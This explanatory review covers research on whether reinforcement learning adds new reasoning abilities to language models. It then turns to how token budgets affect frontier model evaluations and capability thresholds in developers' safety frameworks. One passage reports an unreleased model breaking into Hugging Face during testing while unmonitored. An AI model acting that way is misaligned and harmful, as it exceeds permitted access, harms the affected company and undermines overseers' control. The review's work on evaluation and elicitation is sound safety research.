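Training has made the model much better at problem A, which it could already solve often, but has removed its small chance of solving problem B. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the results of Yue and colleagues to this effect, in which training pushes some success rates towards certainty and others towards zero.

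To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind correct answers to GSM8K problems that each model got right in less than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On the 2024 AIME, the base model had valid chains for five of the six problems where the researchers could judge validity. These samples are small, but guessing probably doesn't explain most of the base model's success.

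Yue and colleagues conclude that this type of training helps a model find good solutions more efficiently but doesn't take it beyond what its base version could already do. But training on solutions written by a stronger model extended the range of problems a model could solve.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked at individual problems. They found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, got wrong with greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. They then gave the untrained version 64 attempts at each one:

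| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 problems solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

Almost a quarter of attempts succeeded, far too many to be lucky guesses on problems with open-ended answers. Greedy decoding had therefore understated the model's ability. But GSM8K is an easy test by current standards, and the result may not extend to problems that a base model almost never solves.

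Some of the gain from reinforcement learning may come from better formatting rather than better problem-solving. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples, and these models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text. Du and colleagues gave another small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a strict score that counted only correct answers in the required format and a lenient score that counted correct answers in any format. A short period of training greatly raised the strict score but changed the lenient one much less. When they strengthened a few of the untrained model's internal features, mostly related to layout and mathematical notation, the strict score rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. Over another 2,000 training steps, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which suggests that the model had also become better at solving the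 problems.

### Problems that the base model never solved

The strongest evidence against Yue and colleagues' conclusion would be a trained model that solves problems its base version can't solve in any reasonable number of attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning has an obvious difficulty here. GRPO, a widely used method, judges each attempt against the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

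If one of eight attempts succeeds and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is about +2.6 and that of each failure is about −0.4, so training makes the successful solution more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this by training in three rounds. At the start of each round, they gave the model 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what it could solve. They chose ten problems that the model had first solved after little more than 32 attempts and ten just beyond the 256-attempt limit, and trained the model on a teacher model's solutions to them. They then used reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

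Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points on MATH-500 (a set of 500 problems from MATH) and two years of the AIME. Plain reinforcement learning lowered the average by 0.5 points, although Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME rose from 12.2% to 36.7%. Counting each model separately, 538 problems were unsolved after 256 attempts before training. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed to solve 38 that they had solved before. These counts may not be exact, because the published scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply 53 unsolved problems before training, while the count is 86.

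These results conflict with Yue and colleagues' findings less than the paper's title suggests. The teacher's solutions supplied information from outside the model, and Yue and colleagues also found that a stronger model's solutions can extend what a model can do. Cai and colleagues show that very few such solutions may be enough if reinforcement learning follows, but they don't show that rewards alone would have worked.

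Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, without a teacher, to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations in four invented systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. In one system, the letters *a* to *g* stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7. "FWD (ad)" means 3 steps forward and "BACK (ef)" means 33 steps back, so together they make 30 steps back, or "BACK (ec)". Among the longer problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% afterwards, with an average of about 60%.

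Their explanation is simple arithmetic. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it gets all five steps right 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time. If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, the rate for all five rises to 0.7⁵ = 16.8%. A moderate improvement in single steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability. The models' accuracy on the separate steps also predicted fairly well whether they would solve the whole problem. However, training made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

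Wang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new abilities, because they count a model as lacking an ability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling. But the result of this test depends heavily on the number of samples, as their own example shows. A model with a success rate of 0.24%, or about one success in 410 attempts, has only a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so it will probably appear to lack the ability. With 2,000 attempts, its chance rises to 99%.

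The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues treat a problem as within a model's potential if one sample solves it. Harding and Sharadin require reliable success under some set of conditions. By their standard, a base model that succeeds once in 410 attempts lacks the ability unless another prompt or sampling method would make it reliable. If none would, training that raises the success rate to 90% adds the ability.

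### One borrowed word and 4% of the tokens

Counting solved problems doesn't explain what the trained model does differently. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this by giving a base model small parts of its trained version's behaviour. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts per problem. Both versions could write up to 8,192 tokens. They also got the same prompt, which already asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the gain being studied is separate from the gain from asking for a chain of thought.

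| Method | pass@1 | Share of the gain | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | – | 3,248 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% | Not reported |
| Same start, with the base model's own top token wherever the two models disagree | 14.74% | 51% | Not reported |
| Base model, with the trained model's top token wherever the two disagree | 18.44% | 90.5% | 6,217 |
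| Trained model | 19.32% | 100% | 6,504 |

The trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing only the base model's first word to be "Alright" produced about a third of the gain from training. The word was the same for all 120 problems, so it can't have contained a hint about any of them. The base model must already have been able to solve some of these problems more often than it did with its usual openings.

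The unusual prompt format may explain part of this. In about 43% of cases, the base model's most likely first token was "Assistant", which continues the chat layout instead of starting a solution. Any sensible first word might have helped with that. The 35% figure is also imprecise. The base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.26% from run to run, and starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.61%.

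For the much larger gain to 18.44%, both models received the same text at every step. The software used the trained model's token where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens. Results were similar on MATH-500 for three pairs of models.

The 4% comes to about 250 tokens in a typical answer, each chosen by a model that had the problem and the solution so far as input. Unlike "Alright", these tokens could contain information about the particular problem. The experiment shows that the base model could write most of a good solution with this guidance, but not that it could have reached 18.44% without it.

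One problem is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The base model failed all 16 times. It could split the equation into two simpler ones, but it never checked whether they had a solution in common. With the borrowed tokens, it counted 51 solutions to one equation and 67 to the other, and added them to get 118. The base model would then have started a new heading, but the trained model supplied "Wait" instead. The base model then wrote most of a check, which found (0, 0) in both lists, and gave the correct answer, 117.

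### Was it the choice of words or the extra length?

The borrowed tokens also nearly doubled the length of the answers, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. The base model may have done better because the trained model steered it towards better steps, or because it had about 3,000 more forward passes. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare answers of equal length, so their results can't fully separate these causes, though several of their other experiments narrow the possibilities.

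The best of these, in the third row of the table, follows the same rule for finding disagreements but uses the base model's most likely token instead of the trained model's. It scored 3.7 points less, so the gain depends on which token fills those positions. But the trained model's choices may have helped partly by leading to longer answers, and the lengths for this condition are unknown.

Prompting more reflection didn't work. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. But inserting "Wait" after certain formulas lowered the base model's score to 4.48%, and inserting it after an "Alright" opening lowered the score to 0.26%. A pause in the wrong place can interrupt reasoning that was going well. In a sample of successful answers, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and only a few were words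 such as "Wait".

A correct answer didn't need to be especially long, either. The solution that found 117 took 2,085 tokens, well below the base model's average. In another answer, the word "Wait" prompted a check of a false assumption about a rhombus, but the model kept the assumption and got the problem wrong. Two examples can't settle the question, but they show that the model needs both to make a useful choice and to carry it out.

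Zhang and colleagues also tested power sampling, which is meant to improve a base model by making its likely answers more likely. The method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, here the fourth, and rescales the results to add up to 1. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 2⁴ = 16 times as likely. Karan and Du, who proposed the method for reasoning, had reported results close to those of reinforcement learning on MATH-500. If training only made the base model's likely answers more likely, power sampling should produce much of the same gain.

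On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 71.10% to 73.45%, far below the trained model's 84.37%. It had no clear benefit on the AIME problems. On those from 2022 to 2024, it scored 10.00%, the same as ordinary sampling. On those from 2025, it scored 13.75%, but greedy decoding scored 13.33% with much less computation, because power sampling repeatedly rewrites parts of each answer. So extra computation doesn't automatically help, even when it is used to work on the problem.

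This counts against the simplest version of the revealed-ability explanation, in which the base model's most probable answers are already correct. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the software can only approximate power sampling. On the AIME, the share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, so the procedure may have caused some of the failures.

With many attempts, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern as Yue and colleagues:

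| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.26% | 31.02% | 43.29% | 61.64% |
| Trained model | 19.77% | 39.41% | 51.85% | 61.40% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 18.98% | 41.69% | 54.73% | 67.50% |

The trained model's lead had disappeared by 256 attempts. The combination of the two models solved more problems than the trained model, probably because its answers stayed more varied, but the combination's lead over the base model at 256 attempts could still be chance. The trained model's choices can help more when another model writes the rest, so its own pass@256 understates how useful they are.

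### Predicting what training can reach

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the two sides have mostly studied models with different starting points. Qu proposes measuring, before training, how often the base model produces a complete correct solution and how reliably it performs each step when a tester sets that step up. If the model does well on both, reinforcement learning can make its existing solutions more common. If it can do the steps but almost never completes a solution, it has trouble combining them. If it can't do the steps either, it probably needs other training first.

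Qu tested this with two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the result. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Small models first learned one or both operations from examples, and some also saw examples that combined them. They then all had the same reinforcement learning on combined problems, with a reward only for a completely correct solution. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on 150 new problems:

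| What the model learned first | pass@1 before | pass@64 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |

The model in the second row could perform each operation perfectly, but reinforcement learning didn't help because the model never produced a complete solution to reward. Reinforcement learning did help once a few examples combining operations were added. The need for something to reward also helps explain why Wang and colleagues' models could learn from single operations. Training rewarded each operation, so it could improve the steps without a complete solution to a longer problem.

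After learning F and G separately, Gemma-3-1B also solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts, but in its case reinforcement learning raised pass@1 to 47.6%. Qu checked the training records and found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before training began. Those rare successes were apparently enough to start the learning, so it would have been wrong to infer from a pass@64 of zero on the test that the model had nothing to build on.

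Measuring the steps separately was also unreliable. Some models that had learned only F and were then given 300 combined examples could use G in complete solutions, but could almost never perform it alone when asked. Qu accepts that the experiments don't yet show that testing separate steps improves on predictions made from complete solutions.

A success that appears only after many attempts may also be of little use for training. Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, trained models on their own correct answers to problems that they had failed with greedy decoding but solved within eight samples. This training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on a logic test from 50.33% to 62.59%. The gains came from problems the model solved in the first few samples, while problems that took more samples added nothing overall. The questions were multiple-choice, and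 eight random guesses among four options include the right one 90% of the time, so some of the later successes may have been luck.

Success at large *k* is therefore only a proxy for what a base model can do. It can overstate ability when guesses count as solutions and understate it when too few attempts happen to succeed. As Liu and colleagues point out, failing to find a solution within a fixed number of samples doesn't mean its probability is zero. If a model fails 128 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, by the usual statistical rule that Wang and colleagues apply.

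The result also depends on the prompt, the sampling method and the token limit. In Cai and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B solved 23.3% of the 2024 AIME problems and 12.2% of the 2025 ones in 256 attempts before the curriculum. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the base version of Qwen3-8B solved 68.3% of the problems from four years of AIME in the same number of attempts. Cai and colleagues also started with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which had already learned to reason at length, but it solved none of the 2024 problems on its first attempt. Many of the problems they counted as unsolvable for a model may have been solvable with a different prompt or a longer answer.

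## Frontier models tested at different compute budgets

In the AIME tests by Zhang and colleagues, a model could write up to about 8,000 tokens per answer. Companies now run the strongest models as agents, which write some text, use a tool such as a Python interpreter, read the result and then continue. An agent can use millions of tokens on one task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how much scores depend on the number of tokens a model is allowed to use. They argue that a low score may reflect the test's setup rather than the model's "underlying capability".

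### More tokens, summaries and repeated answers

The main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. Each attempted five benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's results from two hacking tests, which brought the total to 12 models.

When a model's context grew past 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and continued from the summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. A second model ended the run when three or more answers in a row meant the same thing. In half of the runs on the main benchmarks, the software showed the model after each submission whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). In the other half, the model got only the message "Your answer has been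 saved".

The table shows the average gain in points between the usual published budget, or the top of its range, and the study's cap.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain | Models still improving at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 expert-level maths problems | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | Mixed; the two oldest levelled off first |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | Opus 4.6, and with feedback also Opus 4 |
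| TerminalBench | 86 tasks at a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 software engineering tasks | Up to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | Mixed, with no clear pattern |
| HealthBench | 100 medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | None |
| Cyber CTFs | 71 short hacking challenges | – | 50 million | – | All ten |
| The Last Ones | One simulated 32-step attack on a company network | – | 100 million | – | Three of five |

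The two large gains are imprecise. They varied between models by ±11.0 and ±10.4 points, almost as much as the averages. A single FrontierMath problem is also worth more than 8 points.

TerminalBench is also more sensitive to the budget than its gain suggests. Its cap was only 1.4 times the top of the usual range, while the cap for Humanity's Last Exam was 78 times the usual budget. Per tenfold increase in tokens, the gains are about 12 points on FrontierMath, 9 on TerminalBench, 6 on Humanity's Last Exam, 1 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 on HealthBench. The measured gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up for general readers, starts at 1 million tokens and reports gains of about 25% on the two software benchmarks by 10 million. Most of the improvement on SWE-Bench Pro therefore comes before the original paper's comparison begins.

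McFadyen and colleagues count a model's score as having levelled off if the last doubling of the compute budget added less than about 0.3 points. On The Last Ones, a simulated cyber attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, and the much newer Claude Mythos Preview levelled off at a high one. AISI's earlier *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* included the same attack and found no plateau in seven models released up to February 2026.

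A flat curve doesn't always mean that the extra tokens were useless, because many runs ended before using them. Without feedback, only 6% of FrontierMath runs, 2% of Humanity's Last Exam runs and no HealthBench runs used the whole budget. The others ended because the model kept giving the same answer. On TerminalBench, the only main benchmark on which all six models were still improving, 34% of runs used the whole budget. On the other benchmarks, a different prompt might have got the models to keep trying new approaches.

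### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can score higher because it solves new tasks, because it solves the same tasks more consistently, or because it needs fewer tokens and so finishes more often within the budget. McFadyen and colleagues measured each of these separately:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs for the tasks within its reach.
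- Reliability is the share of runs in which it solves those tasks.

The next table converts their statistical estimates into the change from the oldest model to the newest, for a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach | Output tokens per solved task | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber CTFs | +48.8 points | −75% | +21.8 points |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 points | −33% | +14.6 points |
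| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 points | −19% | +10.2 points |
| FrontierMath | +63.1 points | No clear change | +60.5 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 points | No clear change | +22.3 points |
| HealthBench | +9.7 points | −49% | No clear change |

Newer models thus improved mainly by solving a wider range of tasks and solving them more reliably. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking challenges, the range widened most among the harder tasks. The older models had the same token budget, so tokens alone weren't enough to match the newer ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much computation when answering to make up for it.

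The two-run rule is meant to exclude lucky successes, but it also makes reach depend on reliability. With five runs, a task that a model solves 20% of the time has a 26% chance of counting as reached. If a newer model solves it 60% of the time, the chance is 91%. The task will probably count as newly reached, even though the older model could already solve it occasionally. The same problem arises when researchers use repeated sampling to decide whether reinforcement learning created an ability.

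### What the word "incorrect" adds

The models, tasks and budgets were the same in both feedback conditions, so comparing the two helps to isolate the effect of the information supplied to the model. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit more answers raised its success rate by 25.2 points when the software marked each answer and by 9.3 points when it didn't. The 15.9-point difference depended on information from outside the model.

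This benchmark gives the cleanest comparison, since the models had no tools there and McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions. Feedback on submitted answers mattered less on FrontierMath and the two software benchmarks, perhaps because a model could run programs and use the results even without that feedback. On SWE-Bench Pro, repeated submission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. On FrontierMath, it added 7.5 points with feedback and 5.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

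The marks contained little information. The models achieved 90% of their gain on Humanity's Last Exam within 13 submissions, and 13 right-or-wrong marks convey at most 13 bits on average, less than a single token can. The marks seem to have helped mainly by preventing the model from settling on a wrong answer. On this benchmark, 98% of runs without marks ended in repetition, compared with 46% of runs with marks, and about half of the runs with marks ended with a correct answer. Successful runs with marks also used slightly more submissions than successful runs without them. The 15.9 points therefore came from both the supplied information and the extra attempts, since the marks were useful only because the model could try again.

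The 9.3 points without feedback also include the effect of extra attempts. A model that gave the right answer second and a wrong one third still got credit, even though it couldn't tell the user which was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Success rates didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct answer kept it.

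### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also divided the same total budget among ten separate runs and counted a task as solved if any of them solved it. At the cap, this raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run. Extra attempts can't explain the long run's advantage, which suggests these models were building on their earlier work, though the evidence comes from only 12 problems.

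The largest gain from separate runs, from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, is less trustworthy. A language model graded the answers, and its scores often differed from those of two stronger graders by more than 0.2 on a scale of about 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they are as often too low as too high. They would cancel in an average, but a task counts as solved if any of ten runs passes a threshold. One score that is too high can therefore make a task count as solved, even if the scores for the other runs are too low.

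Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues studied tasks one at a time in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* and found another difference between long runs and repeated attempts. Successful runs at the same task tended to need similar numbers of tokens. If an agent were making independent guesses until one worked, those numbers would vary much more. Each task seems to require a certain amount of work, and a run that stops too early will fail. Because that amount differs between tasks, the average score across many tasks can rise smoothly with the budget.

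*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) provides an exact standard for extra attempts. It uses 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes or making code faster, on which an agent can keep improving its score. It ranks the results with Elo ratings, the chess system in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose one competitor makes ten independent attempts and another makes one. Each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the odds in favour of the first competitor are 10 to 1. Independent attempts therefore gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the problem.

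Four agents, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, worked on each problem for up to 100 million tokens. At smaller budgets, several gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so continuing their earlier work was better than starting again. At the largest budgets, all four were still improving but gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase, so the same tokens would have helped more in new attempts. On one packing problem, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions scored 264 points higher than using them in one long session, which corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons, and 355 points higher than dividing them among ten short sessions.

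In a programming contest that Liu and colleagues used for comparison, the agents levelled off even though better solutions were possible. Human contestants continued to improve for days, and the top ten overtook the agents.

### Budgets of billions of tokens

AISI and the research institute Epoch AI have found tasks that need far more tokens than the usual budgets allow. AISI reports that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week of work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested finished the task with a budget below 30 million tokens.

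This affects estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. For hacking tasks at an 80% success rate, AISI's estimate for the most advanced models rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. In an earlier post, AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks even with the smaller budget, so the difficulty of the test, as well as the number of tokens, limited their estimates.

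In Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that many software benchmarks stop at about $1 to $10 per task. A single run of one of MirrorCode's largest tasks cost $2,600, and the model worked for 19 days without human help. In June, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 56% of the benchmark. For its public rankings, Epoch AI allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

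However, MIRI found that performance levelled off after a certain number of tokens for models from every release period it examined.

### When more tokens don't help

The curves that McFadyen and colleagues published can't fall, because a run counts as correct once any of its answers is right, even if a later one is wrong. In their design, only the separate analysis of last answers can reveal harm from longer runs. They also cite earlier research in which longer runs lowered performance.

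Other studies have found that extra tokens often don't help. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to reach at least 95% of full accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500. That was the smallest limit tested, so fewer might have been enough. On the harder AIME problems, accuracy never settled, and some answers reached no conclusion at any limit.

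*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares repeated runs by eight models on coding tasks and finds that higher token use didn't bring higher success rates. A higher token limit may still help. An agent that has made a mistake may use many tokens trying to recover, so runs that use more tokens can fail more often even if some of them could succeed only with the higher limit.

### Is there a fixed capability to measure?

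On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual budget, so each has at least a stable score under this protocol. On the hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the data don't contain the kind of true score, hidden by a small budget, that the phrase "underlying capability" suggests. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, makes the same objection to reporting the score at which a model plateaus, since that score isn't well defined if the model never plateaus. AISI calls the last point on a rising curve a lower bound.

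A success rate can't exceed 100%, so if it never falls as the budget grows, it must approach some limit, and the rate at any given budget is a lower bound on that limit. But we may learn little about the model from that limit, since even UNIFORM, which picks tokens at random, would approach 100% with unlimited submissions.

A plateau can also come from the scoring scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bounded score has to flatten even when a related measure keeps rising. When accuracy goes from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, the error rate falls tenfold each time, but the first step adds 9 points and the second only 0.9. A model may therefore still be improving when its score levels off near the top of a benchmark.

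For a given model and test procedure, it makes more sense to treat the whole curve of performance against compute as the result. Several factors contribute to success on The Last Ones. The models' weights didn't change during the test, but the models needed at least 30 million tokens, and their tools gave them information about the network as they worked. A claim that a model can carry out the attack should therefore state the token budget and the tools.

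The curve of scores against budgets also depends on how testers measure it. McFadyen and colleagues took the scores at small budgets from the early parts of long runs. A model that expected to have only 64,000 tokens might have submitted an answer sooner, so its score at that budget could have been higher. METR warns that this method is comparable to separate runs with smaller budgets only if the agent's behavior doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. It is unclear how large the effect is in practice. McFadyen and colleagues also used only one agent program and had no comparison group without summaries, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain depended on the program or the summaries.

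In a separate post, METR (2026) proposes a measure that doesn't require the agent's performance to plateau. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than the agent. To find it, a tester plots performance against cost for both and looks for the point where the curves cross. METR's example is a contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The agent's curve can still be rising at the crossing point, because the measure compares the agent with what people would achieve for the same money.

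## Consequences for capability thresholds

A developer who has plotted a model's scores against budgets still has to decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold and needs extra safeguards. Companies describe these thresholds in words, for example as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and use test scores as evidence that a model has crossed them.

### From a test score to a decision

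OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) describes the process in most detail. Before a release, staff run automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score the company chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability. The results go to an internal group of company leaders, which also considers how sound the tests were. The group can recommend safeguards, ask for deeper research such as laboratory studies, or conclude that the model is below the capability threshold and recommend no further action.

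A high score therefore leads to more scrutiny, while a low one can end the inquiry. If testers used a poor prompt or stopped the model too early, the mistake may go unnoticed because no one looks again.

The framework requires safeguards before release for models at its High level, and even during development for models at its higher level, Critical. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI on 1 September 2026, concluded that the company's model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, after an earlier assessment that it might have. This is the most serious finding the process has produced so far. Reaching that level means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The definition includes tools but doesn't limit what the attack may cost.

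Underestimating what a model can do can leave it without safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. The article doesn't say whether poor prompts, small budgets or something else caused the mistake. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework, which no longer fitted the systems it was building.

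Improvements found after release are a problem because the developer decided to release the model without knowing about them. Its staff test a model for weeks, and users then try new prompts and software on it for months or years. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can test it again, add filters or withdraw it. But it can't recall weights that have been published or stolen.

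### What the frameworks require

OpenAI wants its tests to approximate everything an attacker could get out of the model. Testers use the highest settings, the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If the company plans to release the weights, they should also try fine-tuning. Even so, OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use. It promises to take this uncertainty into account, but doesn't say how large a margin to leave.

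*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the whole purpose of these tests is to find an upper bound on what a model can do. But a tester can't try every prompt, so an upper bound always requires an argument as well as a score.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, mentioned using 1% of compute for elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer before a threshold. The company dropped both figures in October 2024. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence.

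Anthropic also had trouble following the original rules. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations lacked chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N (keeping the best of several answers). It hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer either. The company thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. But chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N are two of the simplest ways to raise a score, and Kojima and colleagues had published their large gains from "Let's think step by step" two years earlier.

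The policy that followed used a more flexible standard. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), from 14 May 2025, required evidence that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without "surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" meant available to a moderately resourced group. Testers had to use models with no safety training to obscure their abilities, and to consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. They also had to forecast informally how much elicitation would improve before the next full assessment.

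A new assessment was due after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines training computation with improvements in algorithms, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. If the company couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. This rule probably offered more protection than any particular buffer, because a low score counted only if testers could defend how they had obtained it.

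Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version (3.4, dated 8 July 2026) has no specific rule on elicitation and no numerical margin. Instead, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, giving its evidence about each model's capabilities and its reasons for continuing. The reports can discuss budgets and prompts in any amount of detail, but outsiders no longer have a fixed margin to check them against.

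Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has moved in a similar direction. The first version, from May 2024, aimed to retest models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Version 2, from February 2025, describes early-warning tests with an alert threshold that a model should hit before it reaches a dangerous level of capability. Testers should give the model suitable scaffolding, and the company may test more often or change the alert threshold if its safety buffer seems too small. A third version replaced Version 2 in September 2025.

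The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published on 10 July 2025, is more explicit about both problems. Companies that sign it agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what realistic attackers could do. The methods it lists include prompting, fine-tuning, scaffolding and changing how much computation a model may use to answer. The companies also agree to leave a safety margin for improvements after the assessment and for the possibility that the tests underestimated the model. The code doesn't specify the size of the margin.

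### What it takes to show an upper bound

A low score supports a claim of safety only if users won't do better than the testers and the model won't do better in use than it did in the test. These two conditions need different arguments.

Whether users will get more out of a model than its developer did depends mostly on skill and labour. If a developer employs 100 people full-time to look for dangerous uses, they will probably find whatever a lone terrorist would, but they can't match the combined efforts of everyone who might study published weights over several years. If the weights stay secure, the developer can repeat the tests as prompting and scaffolding improve, so each round has to cover only the period until the next.

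The comparison also has to include spending on computation, because a highly skilled team that stops every run after $10 hasn't shown what an attacker could do with $1,000.

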